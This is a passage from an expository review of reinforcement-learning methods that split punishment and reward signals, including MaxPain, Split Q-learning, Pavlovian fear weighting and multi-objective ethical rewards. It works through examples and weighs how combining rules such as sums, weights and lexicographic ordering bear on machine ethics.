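The sums run over the next actions a′. The reward channel gives less weight to a benefit if the avoiding policy would avoid the action that brings it. The punishment channel gives less weight to a harm if the reward-seeking policy would be unlikely to cause it. In principle, this corrects a flaw in MaxPain, which counts harms from actions the agent would never choose.

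Early in training, though, both policies rest on poor estimates. In grid-world tests, they became overconfident too soon, the punishment values failed to spread, and the agent took risky shortcuts. Wang and Uchibe mixed each prior with a uniform distribution over actions, weighted by ε. At ε = 0 the priors apply in full, and at ε = 1 klDMP becomes soft Deep MaxPain. Values between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well.

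In the three robot mazes, with the same +5 and −0.5 signals and five runs per method, DQN took the longest routes and collided most. Soft Q-learning was much safer but also took long routes. Soft Deep MaxPain learned fast and found efficient routes, but its collision rate varied more, especially in the hardest maze. klDMP found routes that were about as efficient and had a steadier collision rate, but it learned a little more slowly at first. Five runs give only limited evidence of how steady a method is.

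It is also unclear how much the priors contributed. The best setting for klDMP was k = 1000 and ε = 0.6. If the robot had five actions, as in the 2024 tests, every action had a prior of at least 0.12. By the formulas above, the prior could then change the value of a next state by at most about 0.002 in any one update, in mazes where the reward for reaching the goal is 5 and the penalty for a collision is 0.5. The klDMP robot also had network components for its policies that the other robots lacked. Wang and Uchibe ran soft Deep MaxPain at k = 10,000, which they describe as its best earlier setting, but their 2024 paper lists 1000, 100 and 1000 as the best values for the version with separate buffers.

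### Split Q-learning

Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2019), in *Split Q Learning*, first set out the algorithm whose variants imitate psychiatric and neurological disorders. It has four parameters, φ₁ to φ₄:

Q(s, a) = φ₂ Q⁺(s, a) + φ₄ Q⁻(s, a)

Q⁺(s, a) ← φ₁ Q⁺(s, a) + α [ r⁺ + γ V⁺(s′) − Q⁺(s, a) ]

Q⁻(s, a) ← φ₃ Q⁻(s, a) + α [ r⁻ + γ V⁻(s′) − Q⁻(s, a) ]

V⁺ and V⁻ are the two channels' values for the next state. φ₁ and φ₃ control memory, and φ₂ and φ₄ set how much each channel counts in the final choice. In the standard version, all four are 1. The later version in *A Story of Two Streams* applies the weights to the incoming signals instead.

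The memory parameters also change how large a reward or punishment the agent learns to expect. If an action always brings a reward r and ends the task, its estimate settles near αr / (1 − φ₁ + α). In the later experiments, the learning rate α fell with experience and was about 0.025 after 100 tries. At that rate, a channel with a memory of 0.5 values a reward of 10 at about 0.5, while a channel with a memory of 1 values it at 10. The "chronic pain" agent has a memory of about 0.5 for rewards and 1 for punishments, so it greatly undervalues rewards relative to punishments. In a game of Pac-Man, it hid in a corner far from the ghosts and left nearby dots uneaten, even though it lost points every moment it waited.

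In the first paper, Lin and colleagues tested Split Q-learning on nine computer games. They called the results preliminary and reported that Split Q-learning beat ordinary Q-learning in the long run under certain conditions, such as Pac-Man with normal or only positive rewards.

The second paper gives more detail, and its results are less favourable than its abstract suggests. In one test, an agent chose between two paths, each of which gave rewards drawn from a random mixture of two distributions. Over 100 such tasks, ordinary Q-learning beat standard Split Q-learning by 63 to 37, while MaxPain beat ordinary Q-learning by 53 to 47. Ordinary Q-learning won at least 72 of the 100 tasks against each of the agents modelled on disorders.

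The agents modelled on chronic pain and Parkinson's disease performed best in the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws cards from four decks. Two decks pay 100 per card but lose an average of 125, and the other two pay 50 and lose an average of 25. An agent that counts losses double values the good decks at 150 more per card than the bad ones, when the true difference is 50. This bias helps in the task because the decks with the largest losses are also the worst overall.

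In Pac-Man, Lin and colleagues also changed the scoring every ten rounds by silencing a channel, multiplying it by 100 or reversing its sign. Split Q-learning beat ordinary Q-learning in all of these conditions and with fixed scoring. MaxPain did poorly, but it may not have been the version that Wang and Uchibe extended. Lin and colleagues say it picks the next action for both channels from a shared total value, whereas Wang and Uchibe say each channel uses its own values.

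### How much fear is useful

The Pac-Man agent in the corner is an extreme case of a problem that Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*. Their agent has one system that learns from rewards and punishments together, and a second that learns only from punishment and pushes the agent to withdraw. They call the second system Pavlovian fear, after the reflexes that animals learn to associate with a signal. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much fear controls the agent's choices.

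The first experiments used fixed fear weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in a simulated grid with painful squares. Increasing the weight reduced pain but added steps to the goal. At 0.9, however, the agent did badly on both counts because it lost track of the goal and wandered into painful squares. In another maze with three routes, increasing the weight reduced pain up to 0.7, but going higher could increase pain.

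Fear also limits what an agent discovers. In a T-shaped maze, one arm held a small reward and the other held a larger one behind a painful patch. The larger reward was slightly better even after accounting for the pain and delay. An agent without fear chose each reward about equally often. Agents with a fixed fear weight increasingly chose the smaller reward and learned little about the value of the squares leading to the larger one. Mahajan and colleagues see an advantage in this, since a later gain cannot erase the memory of pain. Such avoidance is useful when an injury could be fatal, but in this maze it steered the agents away from the better option.

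Their solution is to make fear depend on uncertainty. The agent keeps a running average of the size of its prediction errors and sets ω in proportion to it, up to a maximum of 1, so it is cautious in an unfamiliar place and less cautious as events become predictable. This agent received almost as little pain as the one with a fixed weight of 0.5 and reached the goal in far fewer steps. Its weight settled at 0.42 because one move in ten still went wrong at random.

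To see whether people do something similar, Mahajan and colleagues gave 28 volunteers a virtual-reality task in which they could touch a jellyfish or pull back, and risked a mild electric shock. For two of the four types of jellyfish, the chance of a shock in the first half was 50 per cent whichever they chose. In the second half, the correct choice avoided a shock 80 per cent of the time. Participants received about 89 shocks in 240 trials, against the 120 expected by chance.

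Direct tests of participants' choices and reaction times found no significant effect of fear. A model with flexible fear fit the data better than one with fixed fear, but this is weaker evidence. Uncertainty only fell during the experiment, so the effect of rising uncertainty remains untested. Mahajan and colleagues also accept that a single system with greater sensitivity to punishment might behave the same way.

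### From collisions to wrongs

In these experiments, the learner itself suffered the punishments, which were mostly collisions, lost points and electric shocks. None tested whether an agent can learn not to wrong someone else. To use MaxPain for ethics, a designer would have to send a signal through the punishment channel whenever the agent wronged someone. A person or a program would have to identify those wrongs, because no sensor can detect a broken promise the way a bumper detects a collision.

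A robot that learns from its collisions can hit a few walls without doing much harm. An ethical agent that learned the same way would have to lie to people and hurt them to find out that it should not. As its conduct improved, it would have too few wrongs to learn from, just as the maze robots had too few collisions.

Training an agent in simulation hurts nobody, but the programmer decides how a simulated person reacts to a lie, and so must already know which acts are wrong. The agent could still learn which situations tend to lead to those acts. An agent could also learn from other people's mistakes, which Mahajan considers far better than suffering the consequences oneself. Q-learning can use records of what others did, and so could a punishment channel, though it wouldn't learn about wrongs missing from the records.

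Another risk of worst-case learning is that the punishment channel has to learn how to bring about the worst outcome of each action in order to find it. In Wang and Uchibe's U-shaped maze, a robot that chose actions with the lowest punishment values headed for the walls from a distance, while the safe robot used the same values but chose the highest. A moral version would contain a far-sighted plan for doing wrong, and the machine would carry it out if a single sign were reversed.

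Even with the correct sign, the worst-case rule gives low values to any situation in which the agent could do serious harm, whether or not it would. A care robot that helps frail patients out of bed is in such situations all day, so it would learn to keep away from the people it is supposed to help. Keeping away is safe if the designer punishes only collisions, but leaving a patient on the floor may itself be wrong. If the designer punishes neglect as well, keeping away also brings punishment, and the robot has to compare two harms.

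Mahajan and colleagues' flexible fear is also hard to apply to ethical choices. An agent can reasonably fear pain less once the pain is predictable, because it can then plan around it. But by the same rule, an agent that knew exactly whom its lie would hurt would fear lying less than one that was unsure, and people usually judge a lie more harshly when the liar knows whom it will hurt.

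## Punishing broken norms and rewarding praiseworthy acts

In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) use two moral scores to distinguish what an agent must do from what would merely be good to do. The agent receives a punishment when it breaks a moral norm and a reward when it does something praiseworthy.

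### Why duty alone is not enough

Moral philosophers traditionally sorted actions into the obligatory, the forbidden, and the merely permitted, which were neither good nor bad. In 1958 J. O. Urmson objected that this scheme has no place for saintly or heroic acts. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades does something admirable, yet nobody would have blamed him for holding back. His act is not a duty, but it hardly belongs with morally neutral acts such as going for a walk.

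Roderick Chisholm generalised the point in 1963 by asking of every act whether it is good or bad to do and whether it is good or bad to omit. Keeping a promise is good to do and bad to omit, while the soldier's sacrifice is good to do but not bad to omit. Neither a scale that records only how good an act is nor a list of duties can separate these cases.

David Heyd's *Supererogation* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the difference to two sides of morality, duties and ideals. Duties are relatively fixed, and it is usually clear whether someone has fulfilled them. Ideals such as generosity are open-ended, since a person can always be more generous. Society can demand that everyone fulfill their duties but can only recommend that they pursue ideals. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues draw on this literature when they argue that a machine needs both a normative and an evaluative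 score.

Some philosophers reject Urmson's extra class. Pybus (1982), in a reply also called *Saints and Heroes*, argued that the traditional scheme can and should include the actions Urmson had in mind. One common argument for this view is that the strongest reasons favor the best available act, so failing to do it must be wrong. An engineer who accepted that argument could treat every good act as an obligation and omit the reward channel. Heyd replies that "ought" can express a recommendation as well as a demand, and that no particular person has a duty to bring about an outcome just because it is good.

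### From a moral value to two rewards

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define a moral value, such as civility, as a pair ⟨N, E⟩. N is a finite set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or obliges one action. E is an evaluation function that scores actions from −1 (strongly against the value) to 1 (strongly promoting it). For consistency, a prohibited action must have a negative evaluation, and an obligatory action must not have a negative one.

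The designer then turns each part into a reward:

R_N(s, a) = −(number of norms that action a breaks in state s)

R_E(s, a) = max(0, E(a))

The normative component punishes broken norms, and the evaluative component rewards praiseworthy acts. An agent breaks a prohibition by taking the prohibited action, and it breaks an obligation by doing anything else while the obligatory action is available. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues consider the two components equally important, so they simply add them.

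| Kind of act | Score for doing it | Score for not doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | 0 to 1 | −1 |
| Good but not required | More than 0, up to 1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Bad but permitted | 0 | 0 |
| Forbidden | −1 | 0 |

(The last column leaves out whatever the agent earns for what it does instead.)

The rule for obligations punishes a machine even when it cannot meet them all. If a care robot is obliged to help each of two patients and both have fallen, it can help only one at a time, so it receives −1 whichever it chooses. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the norms never contradict each other. They borrow their justification from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that in a true dilemma there are good arguments for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would.

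An *ethical policy* has to meet two conditions. It must never accumulate any punishment, and it must accumulate as much praise as any policy could:

V_N = 0 and V_E = the maximum over all policies

V_N and V_E are the total discounted rewards from the two components. The designer wants the ethical policy that does best on the agent's ordinary task. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call this the ethical-optimal policy. Task performance matters only when two policies are equally ethical.

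### The public civility game

The team's main example is a small grid world, which Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) introduced in *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* as a game for two learners. The 2022 version has only one learner. On its way to work, the agent finds garbage blocking its path. Another walker, whose behaviour is fixed, stands nearby. The agent can throw the garbage aside at once and risk hitting the other walker, wait for a safe moment and push it aside, or take it to a bin.

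Civility has a single norm here, which prohibits hitting the other walker with garbage. The evaluation function gives 1 to using the bin and −1 to hitting someone. For its ordinary task, the agent receives 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues found three policies that can be best, depending on how much weight the ethical reward gets:

| Policy | Task value | Punishment | Praise |
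|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0 | 0.24 |

The experiment used a discount factor of 0.7, so we can work out what each agent does. A four-step trip is worth −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 = 4.67, so the Unethical agent takes four steps. Its punishment of −0.5 matches an even chance of hitting the other walker on the first step, and that walker stands still at the start half the time. The Ethical agent takes six steps and uses the bin on the fifth, which gives praise of 0.7⁴ = 0.24. The Regimented agent's values are what it would get if it arrived in five steps without using the bin on half its trips and acted like the Ethical agent on the other half.

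With an ethical weight w, the agent learns from the reward R₀ + w(R_N + R_E), where R₀ is the task reward. At w = 6, the Unethical policy is worth 4.67 − 3 = 1.67, the Regimented policy 1.43 + 0.72 = 2.15 and the Ethical policy 0.59 + 1.44 = 2.03. The agent therefore learns the Regimented policy, which never hits anyone but doesn't always use the bin. The best policy changes from Unethical to Regimented at a weight of about 5.2, and from Regimented to Ethical at 7.

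### Finding the smallest weight that works

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculate the ethical weight, which designers often choose by trial and error. They look for the smallest weight that works, so that the new reward stays as close as possible to the original task.

*Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, Rodríguez Soto's doctoral thesis (2023), illustrates how to calculate the weight w on the ethical reward with a two-option example. An agent can throw the garbage at someone and arrive quickly, for a reward of 10, or use the bin and arrive slowly, for a reward of 5. The ethical reward is −1 for throwing and 1 for using the bin. The agent prefers the bin if 5 + w > 10 − w, so any weight above 2.5 is enough.

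A real environment has far too many policies for a designer to compare them all by hand. The method first computes the *convex hull*, which here means the set of policies that are best for at least one positive weight. It then takes the policy with the highest ethical value and the one with the second highest. If their task values are V₀* and V₀′, and their ethical values are Vₑ* and Vₑ′, the weight must satisfy

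w > (V₀′ − V₀*) / (Vₑ* − Vₑ′)

In the civility game this gives (1.43 − 0.59) / (0.24 − 0.12) = 7. The other policies don't affect the answer, because on a convex hull the second-best policy is the last one the best policy has to surpass. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest 7.1.

The weight of 7 is a poor measure of how much civility matters, because it depends on the size of the ethical rewards and on the discount factor. In *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar used the same game with ethical rewards of 10 and −10, and the smallest weight was 0.7. If the three policies took the same steps with no discounting, their task values would be 17, 15.5 and 15. Using the bin would then lower the agent's task value by only two points compared with throwing the garbage, and any weight above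 about 1.3 would make the Ethical policy best. A designer who copied the weight from one environment to another could easily get an agent that hits people.

In the 0.7 version, an agent using ordinary Q-learning with a weight of 0.71 settled on the Ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

### What happens with only one channel

In the thesis example with two options, either channel would be enough on its own. With punishment alone, the agent uses the bin if 5 > 10 − w, and with reward alone it does so if 5 + w > 10. Either way, the weight w must exceed 5. Using both channels only lowers this threshold to 2.5.

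The full game has a third option that is neither forbidden nor praiseworthy, so the channels are no longer interchangeable. The table shows which of the three policies would be best if the designer removed only one component. The first row comes from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, and the other two follow from their values.

| Components | Unethical policy is best | Regimented policy is best | Ethical policy is best |
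|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Below 5.2 | From 5.2 to 7 | Above 7 |
| Punishment only | Below about 6.5 | Above about 6.5 | Never |
| Reward only | Below 17 | Never | Above 17 |

With punishment only, the Regimented and Ethical policies both score zero for ethics. The Regimented policy is faster, so it scores higher overall no matter how heavily the designer weights the punishment. Punishment alone can therefore keep this agent from hitting people but cannot make it go out of its way to use the bin.

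An agent with only the reward channel needs a weight of 17 before it uses the bin, because the praise of 0.24 has to make up for the whole loss of 4.08 on the task. At a weight of 10, it would throw the garbage and risk hitting someone, while an agent with both channels would use the bin.

Even above 17, the reward-only agent avoids harm by luck. There is one piece of garbage, and the agent cannot earn praise for putting it in the bin if it has thrown it at someone. If the agent could also save time by shoving a pedestrian out of the way, praise for using the bin would give it no reason not to. (These comparisons cover only the three policies in the table. Removing a component could also make some other policy best.)

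An experiment in the 2020 paper supports the middle row. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained two agents together, 300 times in each of three conditions, with a punishment of 10 for hitting someone and a reward of 10 for using the bin. With neither signal, an agent got hurt in 63 per cent of test episodes and the garbage ended up in a bin in 13 per cent. With punishment alone, no agent got hurt, and the garbage ended up in a bin 45 per cent of the time and somewhere else out of the way equally often, as one would expect of agents with no incentive to prefer either. With both signals, no agent got hurt and the garbage always ended up in a bin.

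In that version, adding the reward barely lengthened the average trip, from 4.05 steps with punishment alone to 4.08 with both signals. The experiment had no condition with reward alone, so it doesn't test the bottom row.

### When the guarantee holds

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that an agent which maximises the sum of the two components will follow an ethical policy, provided that at least one exists. No policy can have a punishment total above 0 or a praise total above the maximum, M, so the sum can never exceed M. If some policy reaches M by scoring 0 on punishment and M on praise, any other policy that reaches M must do the same, because a shortfall on one component cannot be made up on the other.

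The same reasoning works if the designer multiplies the punishments by 10, or the rewards by 100. As long as one policy is best on both components, their relative size affects only how large the ethical weight must be before the agent puts ethics ahead of its task, not which policies are ethical. A second theorem shows that a large enough weight always exists in an environment with finitely many states and actions.

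Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues defend the condition with the principle that "ought" implies "can", so nobody should expect an agent to behave ethically if it has no way to. But the condition requires more than the ability to obey every norm, because the same policy must also collect the greatest possible praise. If the agent could collect more praise by breaking a norm, no ethical policy would exist, and the sum might be higher when the agent breaks the norm.

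In the version with rewards of 10, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues justified having two components by writing that the division prevents an agent from accumulating praise while neglecting some of its duties. The division alone cannot do that, because the agent learns from the sum of the two components. An agent that does two good deeds worth 1 each and breaks one norm still scores higher than an agent that does nothing. The assumption that some policy is best on both components rules this out.

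The agent learns from a single scalar signal, the sum of the punishment and reward components. The two are separate only in the design, where the designer must specify which acts are forbidden and which are merely good. This separation also allows a stricter test than a single total would, because an inspector can check that a policy incurs no punishment, whatever its overall score.

The requirement that an agent never be punished is hard to meet when the result depends on other people. Rodríguez Soto's thesis includes a study of a conversational agent that asks someone playing the video game Pong for feedback. The agent receives −2 if it interrupts a busy player, if the answer is slow or invalid, or if it waits while the player is free. When the player is free, the agent is punished for waiting and may be punished for asking, so no policy can avoid punishment unless players always give quick,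 valid answers.

The trained agent kept accumulating negative rewards, but with an ethical weight of 0.5 it still learned to ask most of its questions while the player was in a menu. A more lenient definition, in which an ethical policy receives as little punishment as possible instead of none, would fit this case better. The team used such a definition in the version with rewards of 10.

The theorems also don't guarantee that a particular agent will find the best policy. Rodríguez Soto points out that no deep reinforcement learning algorithm is guaranteed to find it. The guarantee therefore applies to small environments in which the agent can store its values in a table. The 2022 method also handles only one moral value, though the team ranks several in later work.

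### Praise that becomes a requirement

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues introduced the evaluative component to account for supererogatory acts, which are good but not required. Yet under their definition, an ethical policy must earn as much praise as possible. An agent must therefore do a praiseworthy act whenever it can do so without breaking a norm or giving up greater praise. The soldier who stays back from the grenade would not count as behaving ethically, even though he would break no norm.

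The civility game is a small example of the problem. No norm obliges the agent to use the bin. The Regimented agent hurts nobody and does only what the norms permit, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write that the only ethical behaviour is to take the garbage to the bin. They choose the ethical weight so that the agent always does this. An obligation to use the bin would have had much the same effect.

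Discounting makes the definition even stricter. An agent that put the garbage in the bin one step later would collect praise of 0.17 instead of the maximum of 0.24, so by the definition its policy would not be ethical. And because praise takes priority over the task, an agent on a street with ten pieces of garbage would have to put every piece it could in the bin, however late that made it for work.

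The 2022 paper concedes that the definition seems too restrictive. It presents the definition as an assumption that the guarantees need, much as game theorists assume that a rational agent always maximises its utility. This explains why the definition is convenient, but does not show that it is a good account of ethical behaviour.

Rodríguez Soto answers more directly in his thesis, where he asks why a policy that earns 95 per cent of the possible ethical reward should not count as ethical. He argues that if some good acts are optional, the designer should leave them out of the moral value or out of the reward. He adds that a more relaxed definition would be interesting for future work.

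Leaving supererogatory acts out of the reward channel removes the demand to perform them, but it also removes the encouragement. If using the bin earned no praise, the civility game would have only its punishment channel, and the agent would never go out of its way to use the bin. With such acts left out, the reward channel contains only good acts that the designer is willing to require, so a supererogatory act is either compulsory or worth the same as a neutral one, a choice the formalism was supposed to avoid.

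Giving the two components separate weights could leave more room for optional good deeds. If punishment has a weight of 10 and praise a weight of 1, the Unethical policy is worth 4.67 − 5 = −0.33, the Regimented policy 1.55 and the Ethical policy 0.83. The agent reliably avoids hitting people, and uses the bin when no quicker safe route is open. John Rawls similarly described supererogatory acts as acts that would normally be required if not for the loss or risk to the person doing them. With a single weight for both components, the agent behaves this way only when that weight is between 5.2 and 7, so a small error in setting it could make the agent violent.

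A lower threshold for praise would also help. If an ethical policy had to avoid all punishment but needed only half of the greatest possible praise, the Regimented policy would qualify. The agent would then follow it because it is the faster of the two ethical policies. Some utilitarians similarly argue that people need only do enough good, not the most they can. The designer would have to decide how much praise to require.

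A machine's good deeds may also need to be optional, because they can inconvenience other people. In the civility game, the agent takes six steps instead of four, and if it were carrying a parcel, the customer would wait longer. An owner might be glad that a robot never hits anyone and still object if it had to clean up the street before every delivery. Some philosophers instead base the permission to do less than the best on a person's freedom to pursue their own goals, but a delivery robot has no such claim.

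### Bad acts that no norm forbids

The evaluation function goes down to −1, but the agent never receives its negative values, because max(0, E) turns them into 0. Punishment comes only from broken norms, and each carries a penalty of 1, whether the evaluation of the act is −1 or −0.1. The negative values are used only to check that the evaluations agree with the norms. If a designer rates an act at −0.9 but does not prohibit it, the agent treats it like a neutral act and will choose it to save a step.

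Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues deliberately give 0 to acts that are blameworthy but permitted, so as "not to further restrict the choices of the learning agent". This also saves the designer work, since only praiseworthy acts need an evaluation. Their 2022 definition allows an explicitly permitted act to have a negative evaluation, which the 2020 definition did not, but that evaluation does not affect the reward.

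Chisholm called acts that are bad to do but not forbidden "offences". Heyd argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that they are not a true mirror image of supererogatory acts. Convincing examples tend to be trivial, such as lingering at a restaurant table while others wait, though some philosophers add ingratitude. No offence is as bad as the soldier's heroism is good, because a moral system would forbid any act that bad. If Heyd is right, an agent that ignores offences misses only minor faults.

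However, his argument assumes a complete moral system, and a designer's list of norms may be very short. Civility has only one norm in this game. An agent that leaves garbage on someone's doorstep hits nobody, so it receives no punishment. Even the Regimented agent sometimes leaves garbage at the side of the path, which many people would call inconsiderate. Rating that at −0.4 would not change its behaviour.

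The designer could add a norm against leaving garbage behind, but the penalty for breaking it would then be the same as for hitting someone. Passing every negative evaluation on to the agent would create a different problem, because the agent would lose two points for hitting someone, one for the broken norm and one for the evaluation. It would be better to pass on negative evaluations only for acts that no norm forbids. The agent could then tell a minor fault from a neutral act, but this would require the restriction that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues wanted to avoid.

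In the 2020 version, each norm had its own penalty, so a designer could also set the penalty for leaving garbage behind at a tenth of the penalty for hitting someone. But leaving garbage behind would still be prohibited, and an ethical policy would have to obey that norm every time.

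## Whether good deeds can make up for wrongs: rules for combining the two scores

The norms-and-praise agent can safely add its two scores only because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that some policy is best on both. Often no such policy exists. Suppose an agent can steal medicine, which breaks one norm, and use it for two praiseworthy rescues. If it leaves the medicine alone, it breaks no norm and rescues nobody. Whether it should steal is a moral question, and the designer answers it by choosing a rule for combining the scores.

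P is the total punishment an option brings, counted as a positive number, and R is its total reward. Both totals ignore discounting. Stealing has P = 1 and R = 2, and leaving the medicine has 0 for both.

| Rule | What the agent looks for | Does it steal? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Largest R − P | Yes, since 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Weighted sum | Largest R − wP | Only if w is below 2 |
| Lexicographic | Smallest P, then largest R | No |
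| Threshold | Largest R with P no higher than d | Only if d is at least 1 |
| Constrained | Largest average R with average P no higher than d | In a share d of cases |
| Curved | Largest R − P², for example | Yes, since 2 − 1² = 1 |

### Sums and weighted sums

An agent that adds its scores follows aggregative consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the greatest total of good minus bad, whoever receives it. The main argument for this view is that an agent that refuses to steal lets two people die to avoid doing wrong itself. The main argument against it is that the medicine's owner gains nothing from the rescues, so the agent wrongs one person for the sake of others. Worse acts also become acceptable if they help enough people, so an agent that scores a killing at 100 would kill one person to make 101 rescues.

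Even when the two scores are added, a good deed makes up for a wrong only if the agent has to do the wrong in order to do the good deed. Past good deeds do not make up for a new wrong, because an action value covers only future rewards and punishments. Unrelated good deeds do not either, because if the agent can rescue both people without stealing, stealing would only lower its total by a point.

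Weighting punishment more heavily makes the agent more reluctant to risk doing wrong. This suits the view that avoiding harm matters more than giving benefit, which draws support from the fact that most people think it worse to injure a stranger than to withhold an equally large benefit. But for any weight w, more than w rescues still justify the theft. A very high weight also stops the agent from doing useful things that carry a small risk. If a rescue has a reward of 1 and one chance in a thousand of breaking a norm, its expected punishment is 0.001, and the agent attempts it only if w is below 1,000. A designer who wants to forbid the theft and allow the risky rescue can choose any weight between 2 and 1,000.

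The agent will never choose certain compromises, whatever the weight w. Suppose it could also take a few loose pills, with P = 0.5 and R = 0.8. Stealing the whole box scores higher than taking the loose pills if w is below 2.4, and taking nothing scores higher if w is above 1.6, so they are never the best option. An agent with a limit of 0.5 on punishment would take them.

The view that harm matters more is also hard to apply here, because a rescue prevents harm. A designer who holds this view might move the zero point, punishing the agent for each person it fails to save instead of rewarding it for each rescue. Leaving the medicine then has P = 2 and stealing it has P = 1, so the agent steals at any weight. The lexicographic rule now favours the theft too.

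### Letting one score decide

Suppose the punishment channel covers norm violations and the reward channel covers rescues. A lexicographic rule that puts avoiding punishment first then forbids stealing medicine, whether the theft would save two people or two million. This is close to absolute deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. People can rely on such a machine, and a mistaken estimate of the benefits cannot lead it to do wrong. But if the theft really would save two million people, the machine will let them die rather than steal the medicine.

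Risk makes the rule stricter than most absolutists would want. The rule keeps an ambulance parked if driving has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a norm and staying parked has none. Almost every useful action carries some small risk, so actions rarely tie in the punishment channel and the reward channel hardly matters. An absolutist might reply that the norm forbids choosing to steal but does not cover small risks. The designer could punish only acts that are certain to break a norm, but the agent would then ignore even a 99 per cent risk.

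Under this rule, the agent also minimises its total wrongdoing rather than refusing every wrong act. It would steal once today if it expected that to prevent it from stealing twice next week.

### Ranking several moral values

A lexicographic rule can also rank more than two scores. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) gives each moral value its own score and ranks the values. The agent does as well as it can on the first value, uses the second to choose among the policies that tie for best, and so on. The agent's ordinary task counts as a value called achievement, which may never rank first.

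If respect for property ranks above saving lives, the agent does not steal the medicine. If saving lives ranks higher, it would steal a thousand boxes for a slight chance of saving one more person.

Each value's score is positive for praiseworthy actions and negative for blameworthy ones. The ranking therefore stops good deeds under a lower value from making up for wrongs under a higher one, but good deeds can still make up for wrongs under the same value. If the designer counts both theft and rescue under "care for others", the agent adds their scores and steals to carry out the rescue.

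Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, some set of positive weights reproduces the ranking. With two values, the proof divides the gain on the lower value by the loss on the higher one, the same kind of ratio as the ethical weight in the civility game. In the medicine case, the ratio is 2/1 = 2. With three or more values, the proof merges the lower ones into a single weighted score and repeats the step. Because the weights combine all the values into one number, an agent can learn from it with ordinary Q-learning.

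The paper's example is a small grid in which a car receives 14 for reaching its destination, −1 for every other step, and −10 for hitting a pedestrian or driving over a bumpy patch. Safety ranks first, then comfort, then achievement. A car that optimizes only for its task gets a task value of 10, while the ethical car avoids all pedestrians and bumps and gets 6. The method gave achievement a weight of 1, comfort 0.75 and safety 0.55, assuming the paper lists the weights in the same order as the rewards.

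Safety ranks first but has the lowest weight, because that weight is enough in this grid. On another street, where the car had to hit either a pedestrian or a bump, the penalty would be 5.5 for the pedestrian and 7.5 for the bump, so the car would hit the pedestrian. Like the weight in the civility game, these weights work only in the environment for which the designer calculated them.

The calculation is also slow. In artificial test worlds, it took nearly five hours with seven values and about 820,000 states, and over ten hours for almost every world with more than seven values.

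The journal version by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, keeps the car example and compares different rankings of the three values. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer ranking values to using a single moral score because it allows for different kinds of moral reason, but they object that the ranking is the same in every situation. They also doubt that achievement is a moral value. If achievement ranks above comfort, the car will sometimes put its own task ahead of a moral consideration.

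### Whether one large penalty is enough

If weights can reproduce a ranking, a designer may not need a second score. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, argue this for safety. They look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible, whatever the task pays. They call it the Minmax penalty:

penalty = min[ R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / C ]

R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards for one step. D, the *diameter*, is the longest average time to finish among policies that are sure to finish. C, the *controllability*, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is 1 when nothing depends on chance and approaches 0 as chance plays a larger role.

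An agent could gain at most about (R_max − R_min) × D by risking disaster, so the penalty has to outweigh that. Dividing by C allows for luck, because if the safer policy lowers the probability of disaster by only 0.1, the penalty must be ten times as large as when C = 1. With rewards between −1 and 2 and a diameter D of 10, the penalty is −30 if C = 1 and −300 if C = 0.1.

According to the theorem, any penalty heavier than the formula's value gives a best policy that minimises the chance of disaster, and any lighter one gives a best policy that does not. The claim about lighter penalties cannot be true in general, because if the safe goal also has the highest reward, an agent will avoid the danger with a small penalty or none. The formula is better read as giving a penalty that is large enough, though sometimes larger than necessary. An oversized penalty also has a drawback, because in a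 grid with lava the agents with the largest penalties took longest to learn.

In practice, the agent estimates the penalty from the gap between the lowest and highest values it has seen so far. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, where any collision ended the run. Over ten runs per method, their agent failed far less often than three others, though it earned less reward. Two of those three had a separate harm signal with a limit of zero, so such a signal does not guarantee safer behaviour than a well-chosen penalty.

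The method applies only to disasters that end the task. It does not cover the theft, because the task continues afterward with the rescues that are weighed against it.

The method also treats all disasters as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and suggest scaling the penalty by severity. But the theorem no longer guarantees safety once the designer reduces the penalty. They add that their agents are very risk-averse. This is expected, because the penalty makes a single number behave like a lexicographic rule, under which no benefit can justify a disaster. A designer who thinks some benefits can will need a different rule.

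### Limits on punishment

A threshold rule ignores punishment up to a limit d and then maximises reward. It lets the ambulance drive, because a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a norm is below any reasonable limit. But punishment below the limit has no effect on the agent's choice. With a limit of 1, the agent would steal the medicine for two rescues, but it would also steal to earn praise of 0.01 if it had no better use for the punishment it is allowed.

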